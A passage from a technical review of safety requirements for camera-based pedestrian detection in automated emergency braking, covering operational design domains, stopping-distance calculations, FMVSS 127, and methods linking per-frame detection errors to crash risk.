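The interviewees disagreed about where to begin. One started with a use case, a short account of what the function should do, then explored where that use case occurs, and finally wrote the ODD. Another started with a narrow ODD, kept only the use cases that fitted it, and extended both as the team learned what the system could do. Neither order is obviously wrong, but a supplier and a carmaker that work in opposite orders can easily misunderstand each other.

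Interviewees also reported that teams make assumptions about the context without recording them as assumptions. Developers who receive the result cannot tell checked statements from guesses. A typical unrecorded assumption is that some measured motion will continue linearly. SMIRK makes a similar assumption when it calculates the time to collision, but its ODD states that pedestrians keep a constant speed and direction, so an assessor can ask what happens when a person stops halfway across the road.

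The developers of individual functions often had no part in defining the context and might have no direct contact with the person who described it. As a result, developers misread the context, and the people who write the ODD do not learn what the technology can handle. Machine learning makes this worse, because whoever selects the training images also limits the conditions in which the network can be expected to work. A developer who does not know the intended context may set limits that differ from the written ODD, and nobody will notice until a test fails. Interviewees also said that teams unsure of the context choose an overly cautious ODD, which can make development and testing unnecessarily long.

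Thirteen interviews, most of them at suppliers, cannot show how common these problems are. The four voters had all been interviewed already, so their votes mainly check whether the researchers understood what they had said. Every interviewee complained that the industry had no standard format for an ODD, but the study predates ISO 34503, so that complaint is now partly out of date. However, a shared format does not bring developers into the discussion or define when a description is complete.

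### Deriving the description from recorded data

Experts can write down only the dependencies that they know about. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose deriving the ODD from records of real operation instead. Each record is a list of numbers that describes one moment. For a braking system, it might contain the car's speed, the height of the sun and the distance to a pedestrian. Engineers label each record as inside or outside the intended conditions, and then proceed as follows:

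1. Set aside a random sample of the inside records for step 7.
2. Remove near-duplicates from the rest. Divide the space of possible conditions into cells as fine as the recording equipment can resolve, and keep one record per occupied cell. Without this step, a car that waited for an hour at one junction would distort the result.
3. Put all parameters on a common scale. Measure the distance from each remaining record, now called an anchor, to its nearest neighbour, and take the median of these distances.
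4. Centre a bell-shaped curve on every anchor. Its height, the local affinity, is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 further away. The median distance sets the maximum width, and isolated anchors get narrower curves.
5. Combine the curves into one score, the affinity, which measures how well the records support any given set of conditions.
6. Calculate the affinity of every outside record. If any exceeds a chosen limit, take the record with the highest affinity and shrink the curve that contributes most to it. Repeat until all outside records are below the limit.
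7. Calculate the affinity of the records from step 1, and set the threshold for membership so that only a chosen share of such records would fall below it.

In step 4, the local affinity of conditions x with respect to anchor i is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ) ÷ wᵢₖ)²)

where k runs over the parameters and wᵢₖ is the width of the curve for parameter k. Step 5 combines the N local affinities:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

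Conditions that differ from one anchor by one width in a single parameter have a local affinity of 0.61. If a second anchor is equally close and all others are far away, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or about 0.85. For step 7, suppose the engineers set aside 99 records and accept wrongly excluding 10% of valid conditions. The threshold is then the tenth-lowest affinity among the 99. A new valid record falls below it with a probability of at most 10% if it comes from the same mix of conditions as those records.

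Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes and on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODDs they knew. For the version that handles vertical manoeuvres, they used 622,110 anchors. With a 10% tolerance, more than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted belonged to the true ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the test conditions in that ODD. The records did not cover large parts of the other 41%.

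The method was much better at leaving out gaps in the data than a convex hull, which is an outer boundary drawn around the data. In a separate test, the researchers excluded situations in which two aircraft were close in height and within 8 seconds of their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points in the excluded region. The method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once it had outside records from that region.

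Christensen and colleagues have not tried their method on road data. It would have a serious weakness there, because the derived ODD shows where records are dense, not where driving is safe. If drivers in the recordings often travelled at 85 km/h on a 70 km/h road and nobody labelled those records as outside the ODD, the derived ODD would include 85 km/h. If nobody happened to meet a pedestrian at dusk, it would leave out dusk, however well the brakes worked then. Experts can exclude a dangerous condition that is common in the logs, or demand data for one that is missing, so Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert judgement. For a system like SMIRK, it would be sensible for experts to set the limits first and then search the records for combinations they overlooked.

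### One description, many images

An operational design domain (ODD) describes conditions in terms that people chose, such as speed and weather, but the detector receives pixels. Abrecht and colleagues therefore distinguish the ODD distribution, which is how often the described conditions occur, from the sensor data distribution, which is what a particular sensor records in them.

The ODD does not distinguish between scenes that meet all its limits, even if a pedestrian is much harder to detect in one than in another. For example, a man 1.8 metres tall could be standing on the asphalt of SMIRK's road at noon, wearing light clothes, 10 metres from the camera. Another man of the same height could be standing there at noon in a dark suit, 78 metres away, with a dark green field behind him. Both scenes meet every limit in the table. Based on the dimensions of SMIRK's camera, the near man is about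 160 pixels tall in the image and the distant man about 21, so the distant man covers roughly one sixtieth of the area. He also contrasts less with his background. A detector could easily find the near man and miss the distant one.

The images can also change while the ODD stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a different camera, or different processing of its images, shifts the sensor data distribution. Evidence gathered before the change then no longer shows how the detector will perform.

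Adding detail to the ODD helps only up to a point. To plan a route through a junction, software needs a description of lanes, traffic lights and road users. A camera-based detector also depends on illumination, colours and textures, which nobody can specify down to the pixel. Abrecht and colleagues suggest using the ODD to decide where and when to record, and recording in varied real conditions so that unspecified details vary naturally. SMIRK's simulated images lack this variety, since every pedestrian is one of eight figures.

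*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn et al., 2023) reports that practitioners use ODDs in a similar way. The study is based on seven interviews, mostly in groups, with 19 practitioners from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants included engineers, product owners, data scientists and a compliance officer. One interviewee said that a team can sort its camera images by the conditions in the ODD, see which conditions are missing, and collect more images of those. Such images can still be hard to find. Images with animals, for example, are rare enough that a team needs a way to search its recordings for them.

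### Detecting that the car has left its domain

A limit protects people only if the function stops, or the driver takes over, when conditions go beyond it. ODDs came up in all seven of Habibullah and colleagues' interviews, and several participants raised the problem of detecting when a vehicle has left its ODD. The researchers call this a challenge because engineers have to specify which conditions the car should monitor, how it should detect them and how accurately. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees knew of no good practice for determining whether a system is still in its intended context. The two studies share some authors and draw heavily on Swedish industry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated studies.

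Some of SMIRK's limits are harder to check than others. The car can check its speed with the speedometer, the type of road with a map, and the height of the sun from the time and its own position. Haze is harder to check because the ODD does not specify the visibility, in metres, below which the weather no longer counts as clear. Checking the limit of one pedestrian is circular, because the car can count pedestrians only with the detector whose reliability is in question. If the detector misses a second pedestrian, the car cannot tell that it has left its ODD.

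SMIRK's safety cage does only part of this job because it runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian. If fog is thick enough to hide a person from the detector, the cage never runs. SMIRK also has no interface for warning the driver.

Christensen and colleagues suggest using their affinity score as a monitor. The score falls gradually as conditions move away from the records, so a car could warn its driver before the score crossed the threshold. The tolerance from step 7 limits the rate of false alarms. Even at 1%, a car that checked once per second could wrongly report an exit up to 36 times an hour on average. A lower tolerance would reduce false alarms but miss more real exits, and the method gives no general guarantee of catching those. It also cannot react to a condition that the car does not measure. Christensen and colleagues have not tested how well the score works when conditions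 in service differ from those in the recordings.

Designers also have to decide what the car should do after it detects that it has left its ODD. Most of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees wanted the documentation to describe a zone beyond the ODD in which the system performs less well but is still safe. A driver-support function can switch off, as long as the driver knows it has done so. A driverless taxi that runs into sudden fog is still moving when it leaves its ODD, so its designers have to specify how it will slow down and stop in the fog.

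## Deriving perception requirements from hazards and context

After engineers describe where a function must work, they have to decide how well it must work there. SMIRK's developers began with a hazard workshop that included all the partner organisations, and identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rate missed pedestrians very high in severity and high in controllability, and ghost braking high in severity and very low in controllability.

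The ratings are not ISO 26262 classes, but they translate roughly. If a missed pedestrian is S3 and C1, ghost braking is S2 and C3, and exposure is E4 for both, the totals are 8 and 9. That makes the missed pedestrian ASIL B and ghost braking ASIL C. In a driverless car the order would reverse, with the missed pedestrian at ASIL D.

### From two hazards to ten requirements

SMIRK must start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, a system requirement that covers both hazards. The developers split it into two requirements for the pedestrian recognition component, which includes the detector and the safety cage. For the "if", the component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar reports a TTC below 4 seconds. For the "only if", it must reject false positives that do not resemble the training data.

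After the split, the component requirement allows some braking that the system requirement forbids. A shop-window dummy on the road closely resembles the training data, so braking for it would violate the system requirement but not the component requirement. The safety cage was the project's main contribution, and the component requirement's wording fits what such a cage can do better than it fits the hazard.

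Six performance requirements then supply numbers. They apply to pedestrians on or close to the road, once the TTC is below 4 seconds.

| Property | Limit | Origin of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | 93% | An example in the AMLAS guidance |
| False negatives within 50 m | At most 7% | "Inspired by" a 2019 paper by Henriksson and colleagues |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | The same 2019 paper |
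| Runs of misses within 80 m | At most one miss in five successive images, in 99% of sequences | Adapted from a 2020 paper by Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Speed | At least 10 images per second | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |

The testers took "accuracy" to mean the share of images with a correctly placed box. Without the separate limit within 50 metres, good results at long range could hide poor ones close to the car. The requirement on runs of misses, as written, allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, but the developers checked their results against 3%. The verification result of 2.3% meets the second limit but not the first.

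Four robustness requirements have no numerical targets of their own. Within 50 metres, the component must perform as required in every situation in the ODD, and it must identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. The team added size and appearance after a formal inspection of the specification. Reviewers from the partner organisations read it separately, met to compare findings, and used the overlap to estimate how much work remained. In the simplest version of this method, if one reader finds 10 faults, another finds 8, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so about 6 remain. Such an inspection is good for finding gaps and unclear wording, but it cannot show that 7% is the right limit when no calculation supports that number.

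### What the stopping distance requires

The 4-second threshold has a firmer basis. Borg and colleagues took it from PeVi, an earlier pedestrian detection system, and checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. A car that travels at speed v and decelerates at a constant rate a stops within

d = v² ÷ (2a)

At 70 km/h, v is 19.4 metres per second. With a deceleration of 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, the car stops in 27 metres. At 4 m/s², which is more like a wet road, it needs 47 metres. SMIRK starts using the camera 78 metres from a standing person, which explains why its accuracy requirement extends to 80 metres. The time the detector has to find the person before braking must begin is

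t = 4 − v ÷ (2a)

in seconds. The table applies both formulas to three speeds, assuming that the person stands still and the brakes reach full force at once.

| Speed | Distance at 4 s TTC | Stopping distance, dry / wet | Time to find the person, dry / wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 56 m | 14 m / 24 m | 3.0 s / 2.3 s |
| 70 km/h | 78 m | 27 m / 47 m | 2.6 s / 1.6 s |
| 90 km/h | 100 m | 45 m / 78 m | 2.2 s / 0.9 s |

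Real brakes take time to respond, and at 70 km/h every tenth of a second costs another 1.9 metres.

SMIRK's 7% limit on false negatives applies only within 50 metres, which is a weakness on wet roads. On dry asphalt, the limit covers the last 23 metres before the car has to start braking, but on a wet road it covers only the last 3 metres, or about one image. Nearly all the misses that could keep the car from stopping in time on a wet road happen further away, where the limit does not apply. If the detector does not find the person until 27 metres, which is just in time on dry asphalt, the car on the wet road hits that person at about 46 km/h.

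A context-based requirement would tie the range to the stopping distance for the current speed and grip. SMIRK may need one even though its ODD specifies clear weather, because the published summary of that ODD omits the state of the road surface, and asphalt can stay wet for hours after the sky clears.

Borg and colleagues consider 10 images per second sufficient because faster processing would barely shorten the total braking distance. That is true when the detector has 26 images in which to find someone. But if a person becomes visible only 20 metres ahead, full braking from 70 km/h on dry asphalt still ends in an impact at 36 km/h, and waiting for one more image raises the impact speed to 40 km/h. People are unlikely to come into view this late in SMIRK's ODD because the fields are open, but on a street lined with parked vans they often would, and the frame rate would need to be higher.

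### Borrowed numbers

The stopping distance limits how long SMIRK can take to detect a person, but it doesn't determine an acceptable miss rate. On dry asphalt at 70 km/h, SMIRK could miss a person in 25 of 26 successive images, a miss rate of 96%, and still stop in time if it detected them in the last one. A detector can also meet the 7% limit and still be dangerous if its misses always involve the same people.

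The safety cage makes a per-image limit even less informative. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps treating that object as an anomaly, whatever later images show. A wrong rejection may count as only one miss when testers score images individually, but on the road it cancels braking for the whole encounter.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge reusing their thresholds and say this allows comparison with earlier research. The drawback is that the thresholds come from Gauerhof and colleagues' system, which detects pedestrians at crossings, where speeds and distances may differ from those on a country road. A feasibility analysis and later tests of the whole system gave the 93% figure some empirical support. But the detector in those tests was much better than the limits require. Even with the cage active, it missed only 3.2% of pedestrians within 50 metres on the verification data. Successful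 braking with that detector is therefore weak evidence that one that only just met the 7% limit would be safe.

The limit on false positives is hard to judge without knowing how often the camera software runs. Suppose radar contacts keep it running for 10 seconds in every hour of driving, and it processes 100 images in that time. A limit of 0.1% then allows one false positive every 10 hours. On a road with ten times as many radar contacts, the same limit allows one every hour. A limit per hour of driving would reflect the harm more directly than a limit per image.

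SMIRK's limit is far stricter for false positives than for misses, which makes sense because a driver can correct a miss more easily. The derivation does not show that 70 to 1 is the right ratio. Calculating it would take a probabilistic model that links detection errors to crashes. Three other approaches replace at least part of the guesswork.

### Thresholds from human vision

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring what people can do. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. The difficulty is establishing how large a change can be before it affects people's decisions.

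They began with a checklist of 1,470 hazards for computer vision, kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent, and chose eight types of degradation, including frost, blur and noise. To compare them on one scale, they defined the visual change Δv. It is 0 if people cannot see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when the altered image is as good as the original.

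About 2,000 people, recruited online, then saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they contained a car. For each type of degradation, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, with five answers per image, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The threshold is the value of Δv at which people's performance drops significantly. For frost, it was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for consistency, which means giving the same answer as for the original image, right or wrong. Each threshold gives a requirement that a computer can check. Up to that amount of frost, the network must be as accurate, or as consistent, as it is with little or no change. A team could check the consistency requirement on unlabelled recordings.

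Hu and colleagues tried this on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. With noise that people tolerate, its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.0045, or just under half a percentage point, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, a model has to show with 95% confidence that it loses nothing at all:

0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145

The result is above zero, so ResNet50 failed the test. This does not prove that the noise harmed it, because a loss of 0.0045 is well within the margin of error. The test requires evidence that the network was not harmed, which is right for a safety argument. But a network with no loss at all would pass only about once in 20 attempts, so a practical version of the test needs to permit a small loss.

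The approach also compares a network only with itself, a limitation that more data would not remove. A classifier that gets a third of the original images right and a third of the altered ones right meets the accuracy requirement. The approach therefore cannot replace SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians, but it could extend that limit by requiring a detector that misses at most 7% of pedestrians in clear air to do as well in any haze that people can see through.

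The thresholds do not carry over to other kinds of images either. On a second set, with much lower resolution, the frost threshold for correct answers was 0.61 instead of 0.84. SMIRK would need its own experiment, with pedestrians instead of cars. Hu and colleagues point out that such experiments are quick, since 5,000 answers at 0.2 seconds each take 1,000 seconds of viewing time, while labelling a training set can take 600,000 seconds.

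Human vision is a questionable standard for emergency braking in the dark, because drivers often fail to see people then, and a requirement based on what drivers can see would not cover the people they miss. Such a requirement also treats a person 10 metres away the same as one 78 metres away, unless engineers add distance as a separate condition.

### Counting only the people who matter

SMIRK's requirements weight all pedestrians within range equally. Public driving datasets use similar cut-offs. KITTI, for example, ignores objects shorter than a set height in the image, and nuScenes sets a maximum distance for each class of object. *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) argues that such rules do not consider safety. It defines an object as relevant if it can change the set of safe paths open to the car.

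To apply this definition, engineers state the car's reaction time and the braking and acceleration it can guarantee. They then list the ways the car and the other road user could come into conflict, identify the legal duties that apply in each case, and assume the worst about everything they do not know, including what the other road user will do next. If the car would have to act in any of these cases, its perception must include that road user.

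Applying this idea loosely to SMIRK gives clear answers. Suppose the car is 78 metres away and someone is standing in a field 20 metres from its path. Even at 15 km/h, the fastest pace in the ODD, this person would cover only 17 metres before the car had passed, so a miss would do no harm. A person 5 metres from the path could be in front of the car within 1.2 seconds and is clearly relevant. Yet SMIRK's requirements do not cover this second person, a gap that the relevance test reveals but a percentage would not. The radar logic assumes constant motion, so it does not treat someone standing still beside the road as being on a collision course, and the camera software never examines them.

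Mori and colleagues developed their equations for motorways, which have few types of road user. They checked the equations for plausibility on recorded traffic and left validation to future work. Their worst-case assumptions deliberately include too many objects. On a busy pavement, where anyone might step into the road, the method would treat nearly everyone as relevant. It also does not specify how well the car must perceive a relevant object, so a team would still need to set a miss rate or a time limit for the people it includes.

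### Finding the tolerable error by simulation

A simulator can help find that limit. Engineers start with perfect perception, then delay, delete or shift detections until the simulated car begins to hit people. The largest error that causes no collision becomes the requirement. For a car travelling at 70 km/h towards a standing person, the stopping-distance formula predicts a tolerable delay of about 2.6 seconds on dry asphalt and 1.6 seconds on wet. A simulation can also include slow brakes, moving pedestrians and combinations of errors, for which no simple formula exists.

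It could also show which of SMIRK's requirements are too strict. The radar determines whether an object is on a collision course, so a camera error of more than 50 centimetres might not affect the braking.

Mori and colleagues note that results obtained in this way are valid only for the particular planner, the software that decides how the car responds. If a detector misses every third image, SMIRK would still brake almost at once, because it brakes after one accepted detection. A system that waits for three detections in a row would never brake with the same detector. A carmaker that changes the braking logic therefore has to repeat the simulations, and a supplier that sells one detector to several carmakers cannot derive a single tolerable error for all of them. Relevance based on worst cases avoids this problem because it assumes only that the planner obeys the law and the car's physical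 limits.

Skipping the simulation would be hard to justify for a system as simple as SMIRK, since the team already had the simulator and the braking logic.

### A requirement written into law

The United States has a regulation that sets context-based requirements for emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. It applies to the whole car, so it does not specify a miss rate for the detector. The table compares its main provisions, from eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, with SMIRK's.

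| Subject | FMVSS 127 | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Speed when approaching a pedestrian | Above 10 and below 73 km/h | Up to 70 km/h |
| Light | At least 2,000 lux by day; at most 0.2 lux in the dark | Daylight only |
| Road in tests | Dry, with high grip | Asphalt |
| Success | The car warns the driver, brakes and does not touch the test mannequin | Limits on detection errors |
| Unwanted braking | Less than 0.25 g beyond what the driver's own braking produces | At most 0.1% false positives per image |
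| Faults | The car must detect them, including blocked sensors, and alert the driver | No driver interface |

The braking system must work for other vehicles ahead at speeds of up to 145 km/h. In the dark, testers use low beams and high beams in separate runs. The false activation test equipment includes a steel plate like those used to cover road works, which a car can safely drive over. SMIRK always brakes at full force, so a single ghost braking would far exceed the limit of 0.25 g.

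The night-time requirement, unlike SMIRK's 93%, is based on evidence about harm. The president of IIHS said his institute had asked for it after finding that existing systems performed poorly in the dark (quoted in Carrier Management, 2024).

The tests still leave out light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, which include dusk, most street lighting, and the 10 and 20 lux at which the Honda CR-V gave uneven results in IIHS's experiment. Testers also avoid rain, fog and driving towards a low sun. From 73 km/h, a car stops in about 29 metres when braking at 7 m/s² but needs 51 metres at 4 m/s², so a system that brakes just in time on the dry test track would brake too late on a wet road.

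Carmakers have opposed the rule since NHTSA issued it in 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, predicted the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive. It challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reports that the group calls it unrealistic to require cars to avoid hitting vehicles ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h).

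At 7 m/s², a car stops from 100 km/h in 55 metres, so it has to start braking about 2 seconds before impact. The brakes can do this, but it is hard to be sure that far ahead that the object really is an obstacle. Deciding earlier means deciding on less evidence, which makes unnecessary braking more likely. In the tests with a stopped vehicle at speeds above 80 km/h, the tester also presses the brake pedal one second after the warning.

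On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. In 2024, a senior NHTSA official described the technology as "mature enough" to require in all new cars, but the agency's current head says that it "has not progressed as much as expected".

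That quotation comes from FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*. Despite the headline, the article describes a proposed rule, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the rule. The proposal would also clarify the permitted variation in test speeds and add procedures for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions. According to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*, NHTSA is inviting comments on whether the requirements are practical, and might reconsider them if there is evidence that unexpected braking poses significant safety risks.

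## Linking detection errors to crash risk

A safety case can state a crash rate for the vehicle and a miss rate for its detector without connecting the two. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found this gap in an earlier template by Robin Bloomfield and others. The template's sample claims are that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template doesn't show whether 87% is high enough to keep crashes within that limit. SMIRK's safety case has the same gap between its 7% limit on misses and the claim that its detector is safe enough.

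A per-frame miss rate cannot by itself determine crash risk, because it omits the order in which the misses occur. Scattered misses would barely delay SMIRK's braking, but the same number concentrated on a few people would leave those people unprotected.

The miss rate also leaves out what the car does next and how often anyone is in danger. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) treats even an egregious perception failure as low-risk if it does not make the planned motion less safe. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) had already proposed setting a separate limit on perception errors for each driving situation, based on the risk of a crash, but did not show how to calculate these limits.

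### The linking argument

ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), developed by Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo and the supplier DENSO, is a template for that calculation. Engineers first identify a sensitive scenario, a driving situation in which some wrong action by the car would cause a crash. One example is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. They then look for misperception patterns, sequences of detection errors over several frames that would cause the wrong action. In the left turn, the detector might miss the oncoming car for long enough that the automated car pulls out. Finally, they list perception conditions, such as rain, poor light or an object's colour, which change how often the detector errs but not how the car is meant to drive.

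For each misperception pattern i, the crash risk is at most

Rᵢ = Cᵢ × Mᵢ × Eᵢ

All three factors are upper limits. Eᵢ is the exposure, or how often the scenario occurs. Mᵢ is the probability that the pattern occurs in that scenario, and Cᵢ is the probability of a crash when it does. The sum over all patterns has to stay within the risk budget, the share of the vehicle's permitted crash risk that engineers assign to the detector:

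R₁ + R₂ + … + R_rest ≤ risk budget

R_rest covers patterns that nobody has identified. Engineers can divide Mᵢ further by perception condition:

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₁ × O₁ + Mᵢ₂ × O₂ + …

Here Oⱼ is how often condition j occurs, and Mᵢⱼ is the probability of the pattern under that condition. A team can derive a permitted miss rate from the budget or calculate the risk from measured miss rates. After retraining the detector, the team only has to remeasure the miss rates.

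The product is a valid limit only if every crash that detection errors cause in the scenario contains the pattern. Salay and colleagues suggest checking this by simulating the scenario many times and inspecting the runs that end in a crash. They also assume that perception conditions occur independently of the scenario, but rain may break this assumption. If traffic queues more in the rain, the car meets more stopped vehicles when its sensors work badly. A wet road also lengthens braking distance, so fewer misses are enough to cause a crash. Treating a wet road as a separate scenario would be safer.

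### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues apply the template to an automated car that drives in a small city at up to 40 km/h (11.11 metres per second). Its detector, PointPillars, uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The car starts braking gently, at 2.01 m/s², when it is 34.7 metres behind a stopped vehicle, and stops 4 metres short of it. If the detector stops detecting the vehicle, the car stops braking and may accelerate at up to 3.02 m/s². Once the detector detects the vehicle again, the car can brake at up to 2.86 m/s².

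Physics and simulation show that the shortest interruption that leads to a crash lasts 0.48 seconds and begins 19.65 metres from the stopped vehicle. The stopping-distance formula, v² ÷ (2a), is consistent with this result. At 19.65 metres, the car has slowed to 7.9 metres per second. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, it is travelling at 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, and it needs 15.4 metres to stop.

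At 10 frames per second, a 0.48-second interruption rounds up to 5 frames. A tracker follows each object from frame to frame and drops it only after nine misses in a row, so the interruption begins after the ninth miss. The shortest dangerous run is therefore 9 + 5 = 14 misses.

Some sequences with gaps are dangerous too, so Salay and colleagues define the pattern as at least 14 misses, consecutive or not, in the 55 frames that the car takes to stop. This definition also includes harmless sequences, such as two separate runs of nine misses, but they still set C to 1, as if every occurrence caused a crash.

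To estimate the miss rate, they ran the detector on KITTI scenes with a car ahead. They tested crowded scenes, those with more than 10 objects within 40 metres, separately. They then added a margin for sampling error to each miss rate p and assumed that the detector's success in one frame is independent of its success in the others. The probability of the pattern is then

M = Σ (55 choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

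| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to M | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped vehicle at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so E is 1.11 ÷ 500, or about 0.0022, and the risk is

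R = 1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷

This probability applies to each frame, which lasts a tenth of a second, so it allows about one crash every 5,000 kilometres. No manufacturer could accept that rate. A limit this high is poor evidence of safety, although the real rate may be far lower, since not every intersection has a stopped vehicle and not every occurrence of the pattern ends in a crash.

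The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they account for nearly 90% of the limit because their test set was small. The detector missed only three cars in that set, so the margin for error is wide, and an exact confidence bound would be wider still. If the team had tested 1,479 crowded frames and found the same miss rate, the total would have fallen almost ninefold. Collecting those frames would probably cost less than improving the detector, but an average miss rate over all the scenes would not have shown that they were needed.

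Anyone who reuses the method should correct the formula for detector performance. As printed, it counts the frames that do not contain the error, but Salay and colleagues use the result as an error rate. If 5.2% were the share of correct frames, the detector would miss about 19 out of 20 cars ahead. The binomial sum also gives their published values only when p is a miss rate.

### Fourteen misses with one cause

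The result depends largely on the assumption that frames are independent. With a miss rate of 7% and independent frames, the probability of 14 misses in a row is 0.07¹⁴, or about 7 in 10¹⁷. If the misses instead come from a single cause that persists across all 14 frames, such as an odd paint finish, the probability is 7%.

Real detectors probably lie between these extremes. In the table, the overall miss rate stays at 7% while the probability that a miss is followed by another miss varies, assuming that the result in each frame depends only on the result in the previous one.

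| Probability that the next frame is also a miss | Probability of 14 misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 7% (independent frames) | 7 in 10¹⁷ |
| 50% | 9 in a million |
| 90% | 1.8% |
| 100% (one cause throughout) | 7% |

A test on separate images cannot distinguish between these rows. The team needs recordings of complete approaches to count how often one miss follows another.

Salay and colleagues concede the point. They consider independence reasonable for typical cars but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it, and they suggest a different formula for such cars. If the detector missed one stopped car in 1,000 throughout the approach, its overall miss rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within the case study's margin for error. But the pattern would then occur in at least one approach in 1,000, ten times the published limit.

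The effect is even larger for a team that starts from a risk budget. Suppose the team allows this pattern to cause one crash per 10 million kilometres, which in the case study means one in 20 million approaches. If misses were independent, a miss rate of about 4.2% would meet this budget. If all the misses came from cars that the detector always misses, at most one stopped car in 20 million could be such a car, and no test set of realistic size could show that the detector meets this limit.

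### Limits that hold for any dependence

Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, avoid assuming independence when they argue that a car is safe. Their example is a car that travels at constant speed and brakes fully once the detector reports an obstacle within a set distance. It hits the obstacle only if the detector fails in every frame before the last point at which braking would still help. The probability that all these frames fail cannot be higher than the probability that any particular one of them fails:

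P(every frame fails) ≤ the smallest of P(frame 1 fails), P(frame 2 fails), …

To argue that a car is unsafe, they instead assume that misses in different frames are independent, which they regard as the most favourable realistic case. They multiply the failure probabilities, and if even this product gives too many collisions, the design has failed. For 14 frames with a miss rate of 7%, the probability of missing every frame is 7% under complete dependence and 7 in 10¹⁷ under independence. A team that knows nothing about the dependence cannot narrow this range, however precisely it measures the miss rate.

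In their worked example, the car meets fewer than one obstacle per 100 kilometres, and the detector fails in a chosen frame in fewer than one of 1,000 cases. The car therefore has fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. If the team has 95% confidence in each input, it can have at least 90% confidence in the result. The ISCaP case study combines several 99% confidence limits without adjusting for this loss of confidence, and Salay and colleagues leave a systematic treatment to future work.

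The amount of test data needed is manageable. For a target of one collision per million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues set limits of one obstacle per 1,000 kilometres and one failure per 1,000 frames. If the true rates are half of these, about 16,000 test frames and 26,500 kilometres of road observations give the team a good chance of showing that both limits are met, with 90% confidence overall. Building a detector that meets its limit is harder, since PointPillars missed about one car in 20 in the ISCaP case study.

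Vaicenavicius and colleagues call their example simplified. It assumes a straight road, stationary obstacles, harmless false alarms, and a detector that processes each frame separately. The last assumption does not hold for SMIRK, because its safety cage carries rejections over to later frames. Failure rates measured on separate images would therefore understate the failure rate at the end of an approach.

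### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a stated limit on perception errors that engineers use in place of the real software when they prove that a vehicle is safe. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), everything the real software reports, at least in a stated part of the environment, must fall within the limit, and the vehicle must stay safe for any report within the limit.

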